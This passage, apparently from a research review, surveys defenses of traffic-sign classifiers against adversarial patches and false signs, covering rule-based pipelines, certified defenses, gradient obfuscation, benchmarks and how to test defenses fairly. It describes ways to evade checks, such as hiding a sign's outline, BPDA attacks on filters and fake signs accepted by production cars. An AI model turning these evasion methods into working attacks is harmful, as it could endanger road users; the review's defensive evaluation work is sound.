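Over all 12 German classes, the rules lowered the normally trained classifier's clean accuracy from 99.38% to 98.28%, or from about 24 errors to 67 on the 3,888 test images. The rules raised clean accuracy for main classifiers that had lost it through adversarial training. For the one trained at ε = 32, it rose from 74.7% to 91.5%.

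The share of flipped training examples also affects these figures. Gürel and colleagues tried 11 values and reported the best for each kind of test: 0.4 for stickers, 0.8 for white-box noise and 0.2 for most of the others. A car would have to use one value for everything, and they report consistent improvements with a fixed value of 0.5. The loss of accuracy on clean signs is less certain, because the paper gives the same 98.28% for values of 0.2 and 0.8, although the value changes how much weight the pipeline gives its main classifier.

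### Certificates for pipelines with rules

Two related projects add a mathematical guarantee, but neither guarantee covers patches. Both limit the L2 size of a change to the whole image.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, split the proof into two steps. The first step limits how far an attack can move each model's output. If a smoothed model gives "octagon" a probability p, then after any change of L2 size C the probability lies between

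Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + C/σ)

where σ is the strength of the smoothing noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 90% and C = σ = 0.5, the attacked probability lies between 61% and 99%.

The second step calculates how much the final answer can change when every model's output varies within its range. Exact reasoning with weighted rules must consider every combination of true and false statements, which is about 4.3 billion combinations for 32 statements. Yang and colleagues instead write the final probability as a fraction and bound its numerator and denominator separately. This gives a valid but looser limit, and it still requires an exact calculation for the unattacked case. They tested the method on photographs of primates and on stock news, not on road signs.

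Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, made the reasoning faster and applied it to signs. They replace the exact calculation with a graph neural network, which has a node for each statement and an edge between statements that appear in the same rule. Training alternates between fitting this network to the weighted rules and adjusting the weights. Zhang and colleagues then treat the whole pipeline as one classifier and apply randomized smoothing to it. The certified L2 radius is

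R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers under noise. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 95% and p_B = 5%, the radius is 0.41.

The sign version uses the same 12 GTSRB classes, with 20 attributes and 58 rules. Some rules connect attributes to one another, such as "an octagon is a polygon". Zhang and colleagues certified 486 images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. The table compares CARE with the best of five methods that use no rules.

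| L2 radius | Certified accuracy, best method without rules | Certified accuracy, CARE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| 0.8 | 66.9% | 67.9% |
| 1.2 | 51.6% | 51.9% |

The rules added at most about 1.5 percentage points, or seven images. Even the largest radius in the table is far too small to cover a sticker, since turning a single pixel from black to white is already a change of size √3, or about 1.73.

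CARE helped much more on photographs of animals, raising certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 from 36.0% to 61.8%. The animal data describes each species with 85 attributes, such as "furry" or "has a tail", and CARE uses a model for each attribute and for each of 28 broader categories, such as "big cat". Most of the benefit disappeared in an experiment with only ten of these models, chosen at random. Certified accuracy at that radius was 22.8% without rules, 29.2% with ten models and 61.0% with all of them. Road signs have far fewer attributes, which probably explains part of CARE's small gain on them.

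### A detector that learned to read "STOP"

A developer can also let a program find the rules. *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad, 2023) uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that fits labeled examples. The system first turns each image into a list of facts. Standard image-processing tools find the colors and the outline, and a text reader called EasyOCR finds words and numbers. A stop sign becomes "red, white, octagon, has a word that closely matches 'stop'", and a speed limit sign becomes "red, white, circle, has the number 30".

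The researchers gave these facts to two learning programs. Metagol needed one stop sign and one other sign to find a rule that was correct on all the remaining images, while Aleph needed eight of each. Both found the same rule:

traffic_sign(A, stop_sign) :- has_word(A, W), closely_match(W, stop)

In words, A is a stop sign if it has a word W that closely matches "stop". The rule uses neither shape nor color, although the programs had both. The word alone separated the training examples, so a longer rule was unnecessary.

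Chaghazardi and colleagues compared this rule with a neural network trained on GTSRB. They tested both on stop signs altered with the method of Eykholt and colleagues and with AdvCam, which disguises an attack pattern as natural stains.

| Stop sign images | Neural network | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% | 100% |
| Subtle pattern | 0% | 100% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | 0% | 100% |
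| Art-style stickers | 6.6% | 100% |
| Stains (AdvCam) | 66.6% | 100% |

The perfect scores show that these attacks left the word legible. None of the attacks targeted the text reader, so the scores do not support the researchers' description of the method as "fully robust against adversarial attacks". The method counts a word as a match if it shares at least three letters with "stop", so a plain black sticker over the first two letters would prevent a match by leaving only "OP".

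The rule can also produce false stop signs. "SHOP" shares three letters with "STOP", so a shop's sign could satisfy it if the system examined that sign. A rule that also required an octagon would reject the shop's sign. Adding other signs with similar words to the training examples could produce such a rule.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues also use descriptions of a sign's color, border and number, but only during training, so the finished classifier does not check its answer against them.

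### Signs that share a border

Shape and color cannot tell a 30 km/h limit from an 80 km/h limit. An attacker who knows about the border check can avoid it by choosing a wrong class with the same border. The choice of 12 classes for the KEMLP and CARE tests makes this problem look smaller than it is:

| Border | Classes in all of GTSRB | Classes in the 12-class tests |
|---|---|---|
| Red ring | 12 | 4 |
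| Red triangle, point up | 15 | 1 |
| Blue disc | 8 | 2 |
| Grey ring | 4 | 1 |
| Shared with no other class | 4 | 4 |

Six of the 12 classes in the tests have a border that no other class shares, but only four of the 43 classes in the full dataset do: stop, yield, priority road and do not enter. The rule "a red triangle is a construction area" works only because the tests leave out the other 14 triangular warning signs, such as "children crossing". For each of the other 39 classes in the full dataset, an attacker can pick a wrong class with the same border, which a border check can't detect.

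For these signs, the defense depends on the content models. Suppose a patch makes the main classifier read a 30 sign as 80. Both answers fit the red ring, so the border rules favor neither. With the invented weights from above, "80" gets 2 points from the main classifier. If the digit model still reads "30", then "30" gets 3 points and wins. If the patch also hides or changes the "3" for the digit model, "80" wins. Both models use the same pixels, so a patch over the digits is likely to affect both. PatchCleanser had the same problem with its central masks.

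The sticker tests did not cover this case because every stickered sign was a stop sign. The 87.5% measured for KEMLP therefore applies to one of the few classes with a unique outline. Gürel and colleagues say they used 12 of the 43 classes because writing rules for all of them would have required a lot of engineering work, and that they chose those 12 for their varied appearance and high frequency. They aimed to demonstrate the method and call their work a prototype.

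Redesigned signs like those of Shua and colleagues could make these checks more useful. If each speed limit had its own color, a color check could tell a 30 sign from an 80 sign.

### Fooling the checks as well

An attacker can succeed without fooling every model in the pipeline. In the worked example, the pipeline reads the stickered stop sign correctly because of the model behind the rule "an octagon is a stop sign". If the attacker also makes that model miss the octagon, "stop" still gets 6 points but "not stop" gets 8, and the probability of "stop" falls to 12%. The second octagon model still detects the correct shape, but its rule holds for both answers, so it favors neither.

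The rules also give attackers a new target. An attacker could change only the outline of a stop sign, so that both octagon models miss it while the main classifier still outputs "stop". The pipeline would then receive "stop", "no octagon" and "no octagon", the same outputs as when a patch makes the main classifier mistake a round speed limit sign for a stop sign. Any weights that correct the misread speed limit sign will therefore also reject the real stop sign.

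Changing the outline may not be difficult. GrabCut separates a sign from its background partly by color, so stickers that match the sky or nearby trees could make it miss the corners of an octagon. GrabCut's lack of a gradient also offers little protection, because an attacker can get around it with BPDA, the method Chen and Wei used to test RLID.

Zhang and colleagues argue that such attacks are hard because the attacker must fool several models at once and make their wrong answers fit the rules. They have some evidence for this from animal photographs, where noise computed against one model affected only a few of the 11 others they tested. They also attacked the main model and the attribute models together on images of five-letter words, and report that CARE remained much more robust than the methods without rules. But each letter of a word occupies its own part of the image, and a few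 letters often identify the word, while a single sticker on a speed limit sign can cover the only digit that distinguishes it from another limit. Their attacks on signs targeted only the main model and used noise across the whole image.

### Faded and foreign signs

Rules about appearance can also fail without an attacker. Snow can hide a sign's outline, and sunlight can bleach red paint until a color filter no longer detects it. KEMLP weighs its rules rather than strictly enforcing them, so one failed check doesn't necessarily change the answer.

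Gürel and colleagues tested this with 15 kinds of artificial image damage and reported the three that lowered the main classifier's accuracy by more than 10 points. With the rules, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 78.1% in fog, from 57.6% to 72.4% with altered contrast, and from 85.5% to 89.6% with altered brightness. These changes affect the whole image. A branch or snow hiding part of the border would be a harder test for models that use only the border.

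Rules written for one country's signs can be wrong in another. Stop signs in Quebec say "ARRÊT", which would fail the learned text rule but pass an octagon check. A Japanese stop sign is a red triangle that points down, so the German rules would favor "yield". Gürel and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to write new rules for each application and that there is probably no universal way to do so. Chaghazardi and colleagues point out that developers can add some knowledge without retraining. For example, if a rule refers to "an animal", a developer can add a new animal symbol to the list of facts without changing the rule. Similarly, adding "ARRÊT" to the accepted words would fix the text rule for Quebec, but the Japanese sign would need a different shape rule.

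## Which defenses fail when the attacker plans for them?

Most of the scores so far come from the teams that designed the defenses. Outside teams have also attacked some of these defenses, and several that did well in their designers' tests failed once the attacker planned for them. Saxena and colleagues cite such failures as their reason for working on a certified defense. The clearest failures are among methods that find and remove the patch.

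### How a blocked gradient hides a weakness

PGD needs a gradient that shows how to change each pixel. A defense can make that gradient useless while leaving the model as vulnerable as before. Suppose a filter blacks out any image block whose average edge strength exceeds 0.1. The filter's decision flips at 0.1 and is constant everywhere else, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and PGD can't use it to find a slightly smoother patch that would pass the filter. A harmful smooth patch may still exist, and an attacker who knows the threshold can search for it without relying on that gradient.

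*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three causes of this problem and a remedy for each. A defense may contain steps that have no useful gradient, like the threshold above. The remedy is BPDA, the method Chen and Wei used against RLID, which puts a simpler stand-in for the step into the gradient. With the unchanged image as the stand-in for a filter g, this gives:

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x)

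A defense may also use random numbers, so that a gradient from one run is wrong for the next. The attacker responds by averaging the gradients from many runs. Finally, a defense may process the image in a long loop that makes the gradient shrink to nothing or grow too large to use. In that case, the attacker searches only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues tried these remedies on nine defenses accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, all designed to resist whole-image noise. Seven relied on blocked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially, reducing four to 0% accuracy. The other two defenses were forms of adversarial training, and the version by Mądry and colleagues still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

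The same paper lists five warning signs that an attack has failed for lack of a good gradient:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the model works better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds harmful images that the gradient search missed.
- A looser limit does not make the attack more successful.

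In the REAP tests, the adversarially trained DINO detector showed the second and third of these signs of a blocked gradient, but the greater success of per-instance patches is evidence against that explanation.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have come to treat the five warning signs of blocked gradients as a sufficient test. The list does not cover every kind of blocked gradient, so a defense can pass all five checks and still score well only because its gradients are blocked.

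### Two early filters

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) tested the two best-known patch filters of the time, local gradient smoothing and digital watermarking. The tests used ImageNet photographs, not road signs, and the same networks as the filters' designers. A gradient attack that ignored the filter roughly reproduced the designers' published accuracies. The researchers then repeated the attack with the filter included in the gradient calculation. The table shows accuracy under attack for three patch sizes, the smallest covering about 2% of the image.

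| Defense | Attack | 42×42 pixels | 52×52 pixels | 60×60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | Ignores the filter | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local gradient smoothing | Includes the filter | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | Ignores the filter | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking | Includes the filter | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The attacker could place the patch only in the corners of the image, where it rarely covers the object. Even this weak attacker reduced both filters to 14% or less.

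Chiang and colleagues attacked digital watermarking with BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), computing gradients as if the defense left the image unchanged. For local gradient smoothing, they computed the gradient through the filter's darkening step. The filter also divides the image into blocks and applies a threshold, and these steps have no useful gradient, but the darkening step alone gave a gradient good enough for the attack.

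Using the unchanged image as a stand-in for the filtered one may explain why local gradient smoothing did better in other tests. Naseer and colleagues had reported that it withstands BPDA, and in Chen and Wei's BPDA test on GTSRB, the classifier still read more than two thirds of the signs correctly with this defense. The stand-in makes the attacker assume that every change to the patch reaches the classifier. But the filter darkens a pixel more as its contrast with its neighbors grows, so many of the changes are wasted. The data, networks and patches also differ between these studies, so the gradient may not account for the whole gap. The filter would probably do far worse on signs against a better attack.

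Chiang and colleagues concluded that patch defenses need proofs, and went on to develop the first certified one.

### Nine patch finders and two certified defenses

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defenses under the same conditions. They used 13 attack methods to compute 94 patches against 11 detectors, then pasted each patch onto a large set of photographs. The main task was to detect people, and the tests included no road signs.

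The table gives average precision for the nine defenses without a certificate, averaged over the detectors. The fourth column shows results for patches designed without considering the defense. Zheng and colleagues show the results for adaptive attacks only as a chart, so the last column states their conclusions in words.

| Defense | What it looks for | No patch | With patches | Adaptive attack |
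|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.7% | 30.7% | – |
| Segment and Complete | Patch pixels, using a trained segmenter | 92.7% | 60.9% | Easily bypassed |
| Adyolo | Patches, as an extra object class in the detector | 92.7% | 63.1% | Vulnerable |
| NAPGuard | Patches, using a separate detector | 92.7% | 75.9% | Vulnerable |
| PAD | Regions that do not fit their surroundings | 91.4% | 76.1% | Largely unaffected |
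| Local gradient smoothing | Sharp edges | 86.6% | 71.6% | Vulnerable |
| Zmask | Unusually strong responses inside the network | 91.0% | 56.7% | Relatively robust |
| Jedi | Areas with very irregular pixel values | 87.9% | 58.9% | Relatively robust |
| DIFFender | Patches, using a diffusion model | 86.6% | 56.2% | Relatively robust |
| NutNet | Areas that a network trained on clean images cannot reproduce | 89.4% | 76.5% | More vulnerable than DIFFender |

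A defense's rank against ordinary patches is a poor guide to its rank against adaptive ones. NutNet ranked first against ordinary patches and DIFFender ranked last, but the adaptive attack weakened NutNet more than it weakened DIFFender.

According to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the benchmark reuses adaptive attacks that the designers of five of these defenses had published against their own methods. Zheng and colleagues designed new attacks for the other four. For NAPGuard and Adyolo, they trained the patch to avoid detection by adding the defense's output to the attacker's loss. For local gradient smoothing, they rewarded smooth patches. PAD relies on Segment Anything and gave them no usable gradient, so they made the patch resemble its surroundings.

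Zheng and colleagues conclude that complex or random defenses are relatively robust, as are those that look for properties shared by all patches. The claim about complex or random defenses is doubtful. They attribute PAD's result to the difficulty of getting gradients through Segment Anything, and DIFFender's to the randomness of its diffusion model. Both are well-known causes of blocked gradients, so a better attack might well defeat these two defenses. PAD would also be hard to use in a car, because it takes about 30 seconds per image. In a test with printed patches, it often mistook people for patches.

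The argument for Zmask and Jedi is better. Zmask detects the strong internal responses that a patch uses to override the rest of the image, so a patch that suppresses them to escape detection also loses much of its power. But the evidence comes from the designers' own adaptive attacks, a kind of test that Tramèr and colleagues have often found too weak. These attacks also had less protection to remove than they would with most defenses, since Zmask and Jedi recovered less than half of the lost precision even against patches not designed to evade them.

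An attacker may be able to evade a trained patch finder without studying it, by using a patch that looks unlike those in its training data. One method in the benchmark computes rectangular patches that still work when clothing bends them. Segment and Complete reached an average precision of 4.2% against these patches, and 71.3% after retraining on the benchmark's other types of patch. Chen and Wei similarly note that RLID does much worse on unfamiliar shapes.

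The two certified defenses, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, scored lower than the best patch finders. With one ordinary patch per person and the YOLOv3 detector, they reached an average precision of 68.5% and 69.2%, compared with 87.4% for NutNet and 32.2% without a defense. None of these scores is fully guaranteed. An adaptive attack can lower NutNet's score by an unknown amount, but part of each certified defense's score holds against any patch within that defense's limits.

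### Stepping outside the certificate

A correct proof of robustness covers only attacks that meet its assumptions. *GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that violates the assumptions of PatchGuard, the defense that discards the most suspicious window of features. The attack chooses which pixels to change. It needs only the model's final predictions, so blocking gradients doesn't stop it.

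Feng and colleagues attacked a PatchGuard model trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They tried 50 pairs of an image and a wrong target class, changing about 16% of the pixels on average, and the model gave the target class in 72.5% of simulated views with different angles and other distortions. In 17 of the 50 cases the attack changed less than 10% of the pixels, and in one example changing ten pixels was enough to make the model classify a dog as a cat. They also attacked all 1,806 pairs of true and false classes in the traffic sign dataset GTSRB, but that classifier had no defense.

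PatchGuard uses a single window to remove the features that a patch can reach, but ten pixels scattered across the image can reach ten separate groups of features. PatchGuard removes the worst group, and the other nine still count toward the result.

Does this break the certificate? PatchGuard's guarantee has the form

for every certified image x and every allowed patch: the answer is still y

To contradict the guarantee, an attacker would have to change only one region of the permitted size in a certified image and get a wrong answer, which would show that the proof or the code has an error. Scattered pixels are not an allowed patch, and Feng and colleagues do not say which of their 50 images had a certificate. Even a compact patch that fooled the model on an image without a certificate would be consistent with the guarantee. An image rotated to simulate a change of view is also a new image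 and would need its own certificate.

The attack shows how little protection may remain just outside the limits. But it provides no direct evidence about signs, and it may make PatchGuard look weaker on ordinary photographs than it is. Feng and colleagues had to soften the simulated changes before the model could recognize even clean images more than half of the time.

A square mask also can't hide a ring-shaped patch. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) compute a narrow patch that follows the rim of the sign and leaves the symbol untouched. The ring covers less than 10% of the image on average, and its color and texture imitate the sign around it. On 265 Chinese traffic signs, it fooled four undefended classifiers 80% to 92% of the time. Printed on A4 paper and photographed from 0.5 to 1.5 m, it fooled the network it was made for in 78.3% of cases and three others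 in 43% to 52%.

Ji and colleagues tested no defenses, but the design of their attack suggests which ones to try. A mask large enough to hide the whole ring would hide the whole sign, so PatchCleanser's usual certificates do not apply. A search for sharp edges may miss a ring that blends in with the rim. KEMLP's border models use exactly the pixels that the attacker controls, but its digit models use only the inside of the sign and might still identify the digits correctly. If a defense could find the ring, removing it would lose unusually little information, since the symbol would remain.

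### Signs that were never signs

All the defenses described so far address attacks that alter a real sign. An attacker can also put up an object that looks like an advertisement to drivers but that a car's model classifies as a traffic sign. No patch certificate covers this case, because there is no clean sign whose class the defense could preserve.

*DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) described an early version of this attack, which altered company logos and blank colored discs until a GTSRB classifier classified them as traffic signs with high confidence. A classifier trained only on traffic signs does not learn how to handle logos.

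*DARTS* then trained the classifier adversarially with whole-image noise. The classifier still read 96.37% of clean validation signs correctly, and the success rate of attacks that altered real traffic signs fell from 54.34% to 2.53%. Attacks succeeded more often on objects the training had not covered, at 11.42% for logos and 6.67% (12 of 180) for the colored discs. The training thus protected best against changes to the kind of image it had used. Similarly, training on noise did little against stickers in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

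The experiment is mainly of historical interest. It trained the classifier on single-step attacks, whereas later methods use many steps. Single-step training can also cause a network to produce misleading gradients, so even the 2.53% may be too low. Sitawarin and colleagues tested the trained classifier only on digital images. Their drive-by tests used undefended classifiers, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time for two of the three kinds of object.

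Researchers have also printed signs on ribbed plastic that shows one picture from the driver's height and another from the camera's. Adversarial training can't help against this attack because the camera sees a normal picture of the wrong sign.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, a method for making false signs that look more natural. DiffSign adjusts a text-to-image model until its pictures resemble a logo or street art but a detector reports a stop sign or a speed limit. In a study with 121 people, 21% took the false signs for real ones, compared with 90% for genuine signs. The sign recognition systems of two production cars accepted the false signs in 97% of trials. Ma and colleagues do not identify the cars or say what defenses they have.

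Ma and colleagues tested three kinds of defense against DiffSign and describe no attempt to adapt the attack images to any of them. The first kind filters the whole image, for example by compressing it, blurring it or adding noise. At high strength, every filter except the one that reduces the number of color levels stopped some of the attacks. They consider none of the five filters good enough for real use.

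The second kind of defense searches for patches. The results below show how often the false sign still succeeded and how often the detector still found genuine signs.

| Defense | False signs accepted | Genuine signs detected |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 83% | 97% |
| Segment and Complete | 58% | Not reported |
| NutNet | 44% | 4% |

With NutNet switched on, the detector missed 96% of the genuine signs (last column), although NutNet appears to be the best of the three by the other columns. A car using it would be more likely to react to a fake sign than to a real one. On photographs of people, NutNet lowered average precision by only about three points, but that result clearly does not extend to signs. NutNet marks whatever differs from the clean images it has learned to reproduce, and a flat, brightly colored sign with bold lettering may differ from them as much as a patch does. Retraining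 it on street scenes might help.

Ma and colleagues attribute the tradeoff to the similarity between genuine and false signs. A patch finder strict enough to remove the false signs also removes the genuine ones, while a more lenient one keeps both.

The third kind of defense checks whether the picture's meaning fits the detector's answer. ContraNet, one such defense, caught the DiffSign pictures without text but missed those with text, even when people could not read the text. The paper gives no detection rates, so the size of this gap is unknown.

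A false stop sign that keeps the red octagon would pass a border check like KEMLP's, which would then confirm the detector's mistake. Ma and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the description of the stop sign they wanted to imitate. Without the text, only 19% of people recognized a stop sign, but the detector still accepted 82% of the pictures. It accepted 62% without the shape and 69% without the color. The detector therefore depends more on shape and color than on the word, which matters more to people. A text reader that requires a legible "STOP" should reject many of the pictures that lack the word, and Ma and colleagues recommend giving text more weight for that reason. An attacker could add letters that the text reader accepts and people overlook, although each added letter makes the object look more like a real sign.

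### What a fair test includes

A fair test attacks the complete system. If the defense removes patches, repaints the image or consults extra models, the attacker's loss has to include all of these steps. In general form, the attacker's problem becomes

maximize over δ: average over r of L(f(g_r(x + Mδ)), y) − μ · s(x + Mδ)

Here g_r is all the processing the defense applies to the image given the random numbers r, and s measures how strongly the defense's output indicates a patch. The weight μ sets how much importance the attacker gives to avoiding detection. For RLID, s would be the area the localizer marks. For a defense that raises alarms, the attack counts as a success only if the model's answer is wrong and no alarm goes off, and testers should report forced alarms separately.

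The testers also have to show that their search works. If a step in the defense has no gradient, they should try more than one substitute for it, since the choice seems to have mattered so much for local gradient smoothing. They should also try an attack that uses only the model's outputs, like *GRAPHITE*, and patches computed on other models. They should increase the number of attack steps until adding more no longer helps. A patch as large as the sign should succeed almost every time, and if it fails, the testers should check the attack for faults before crediting the defense.

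Several attacks together are stronger than the best one alone, so an image should count as correct only if the defended model reads it correctly under all of them. If two attacks each fool the model on 20 out of 100 signs, with no overlap, accuracy is 80% against either attack alone but only 60% against an attacker who can choose between them for each sign.

Tests on road signs must also let the patch cover the symbol, and they must use far more than 40 signs, including some that differ only in their digits. The attacker should be able to use several stickers, unfamiliar shapes and a patch computed for the individual sign. The tests should compare these patches with plain stickers of the same size, as D'Urso and colleagues did.

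The clean score has to come from genuine road signs, with the same settings as the attack test. Reporting NutNet's attack score of 44% without its clean score of 4% would have made the worst defense in that comparison look like the best. Measuring how accurately a defense outlines the patch can't replace these tests. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, NAPGuard outlined patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet.

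Testers of a certified defense should separate the results for three groups of attacks: those within the certificate's limits on certified images, those within the limits on other images, and those outside the limits. Any successful attack in the first group points to a mistake in the proof or the program. The other two groups show how the defense performs without a guarantee.

The attackers should preferably include people who did not build the defense. As Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one method that works, while the defender must show that none does. Outsiders need the code and the trained weights to attack the defense properly. They should also reproduce the published score before they attack, as Chiang and colleagues largely did for both filters, so that nobody can blame the defense's failure on a faulty copy.
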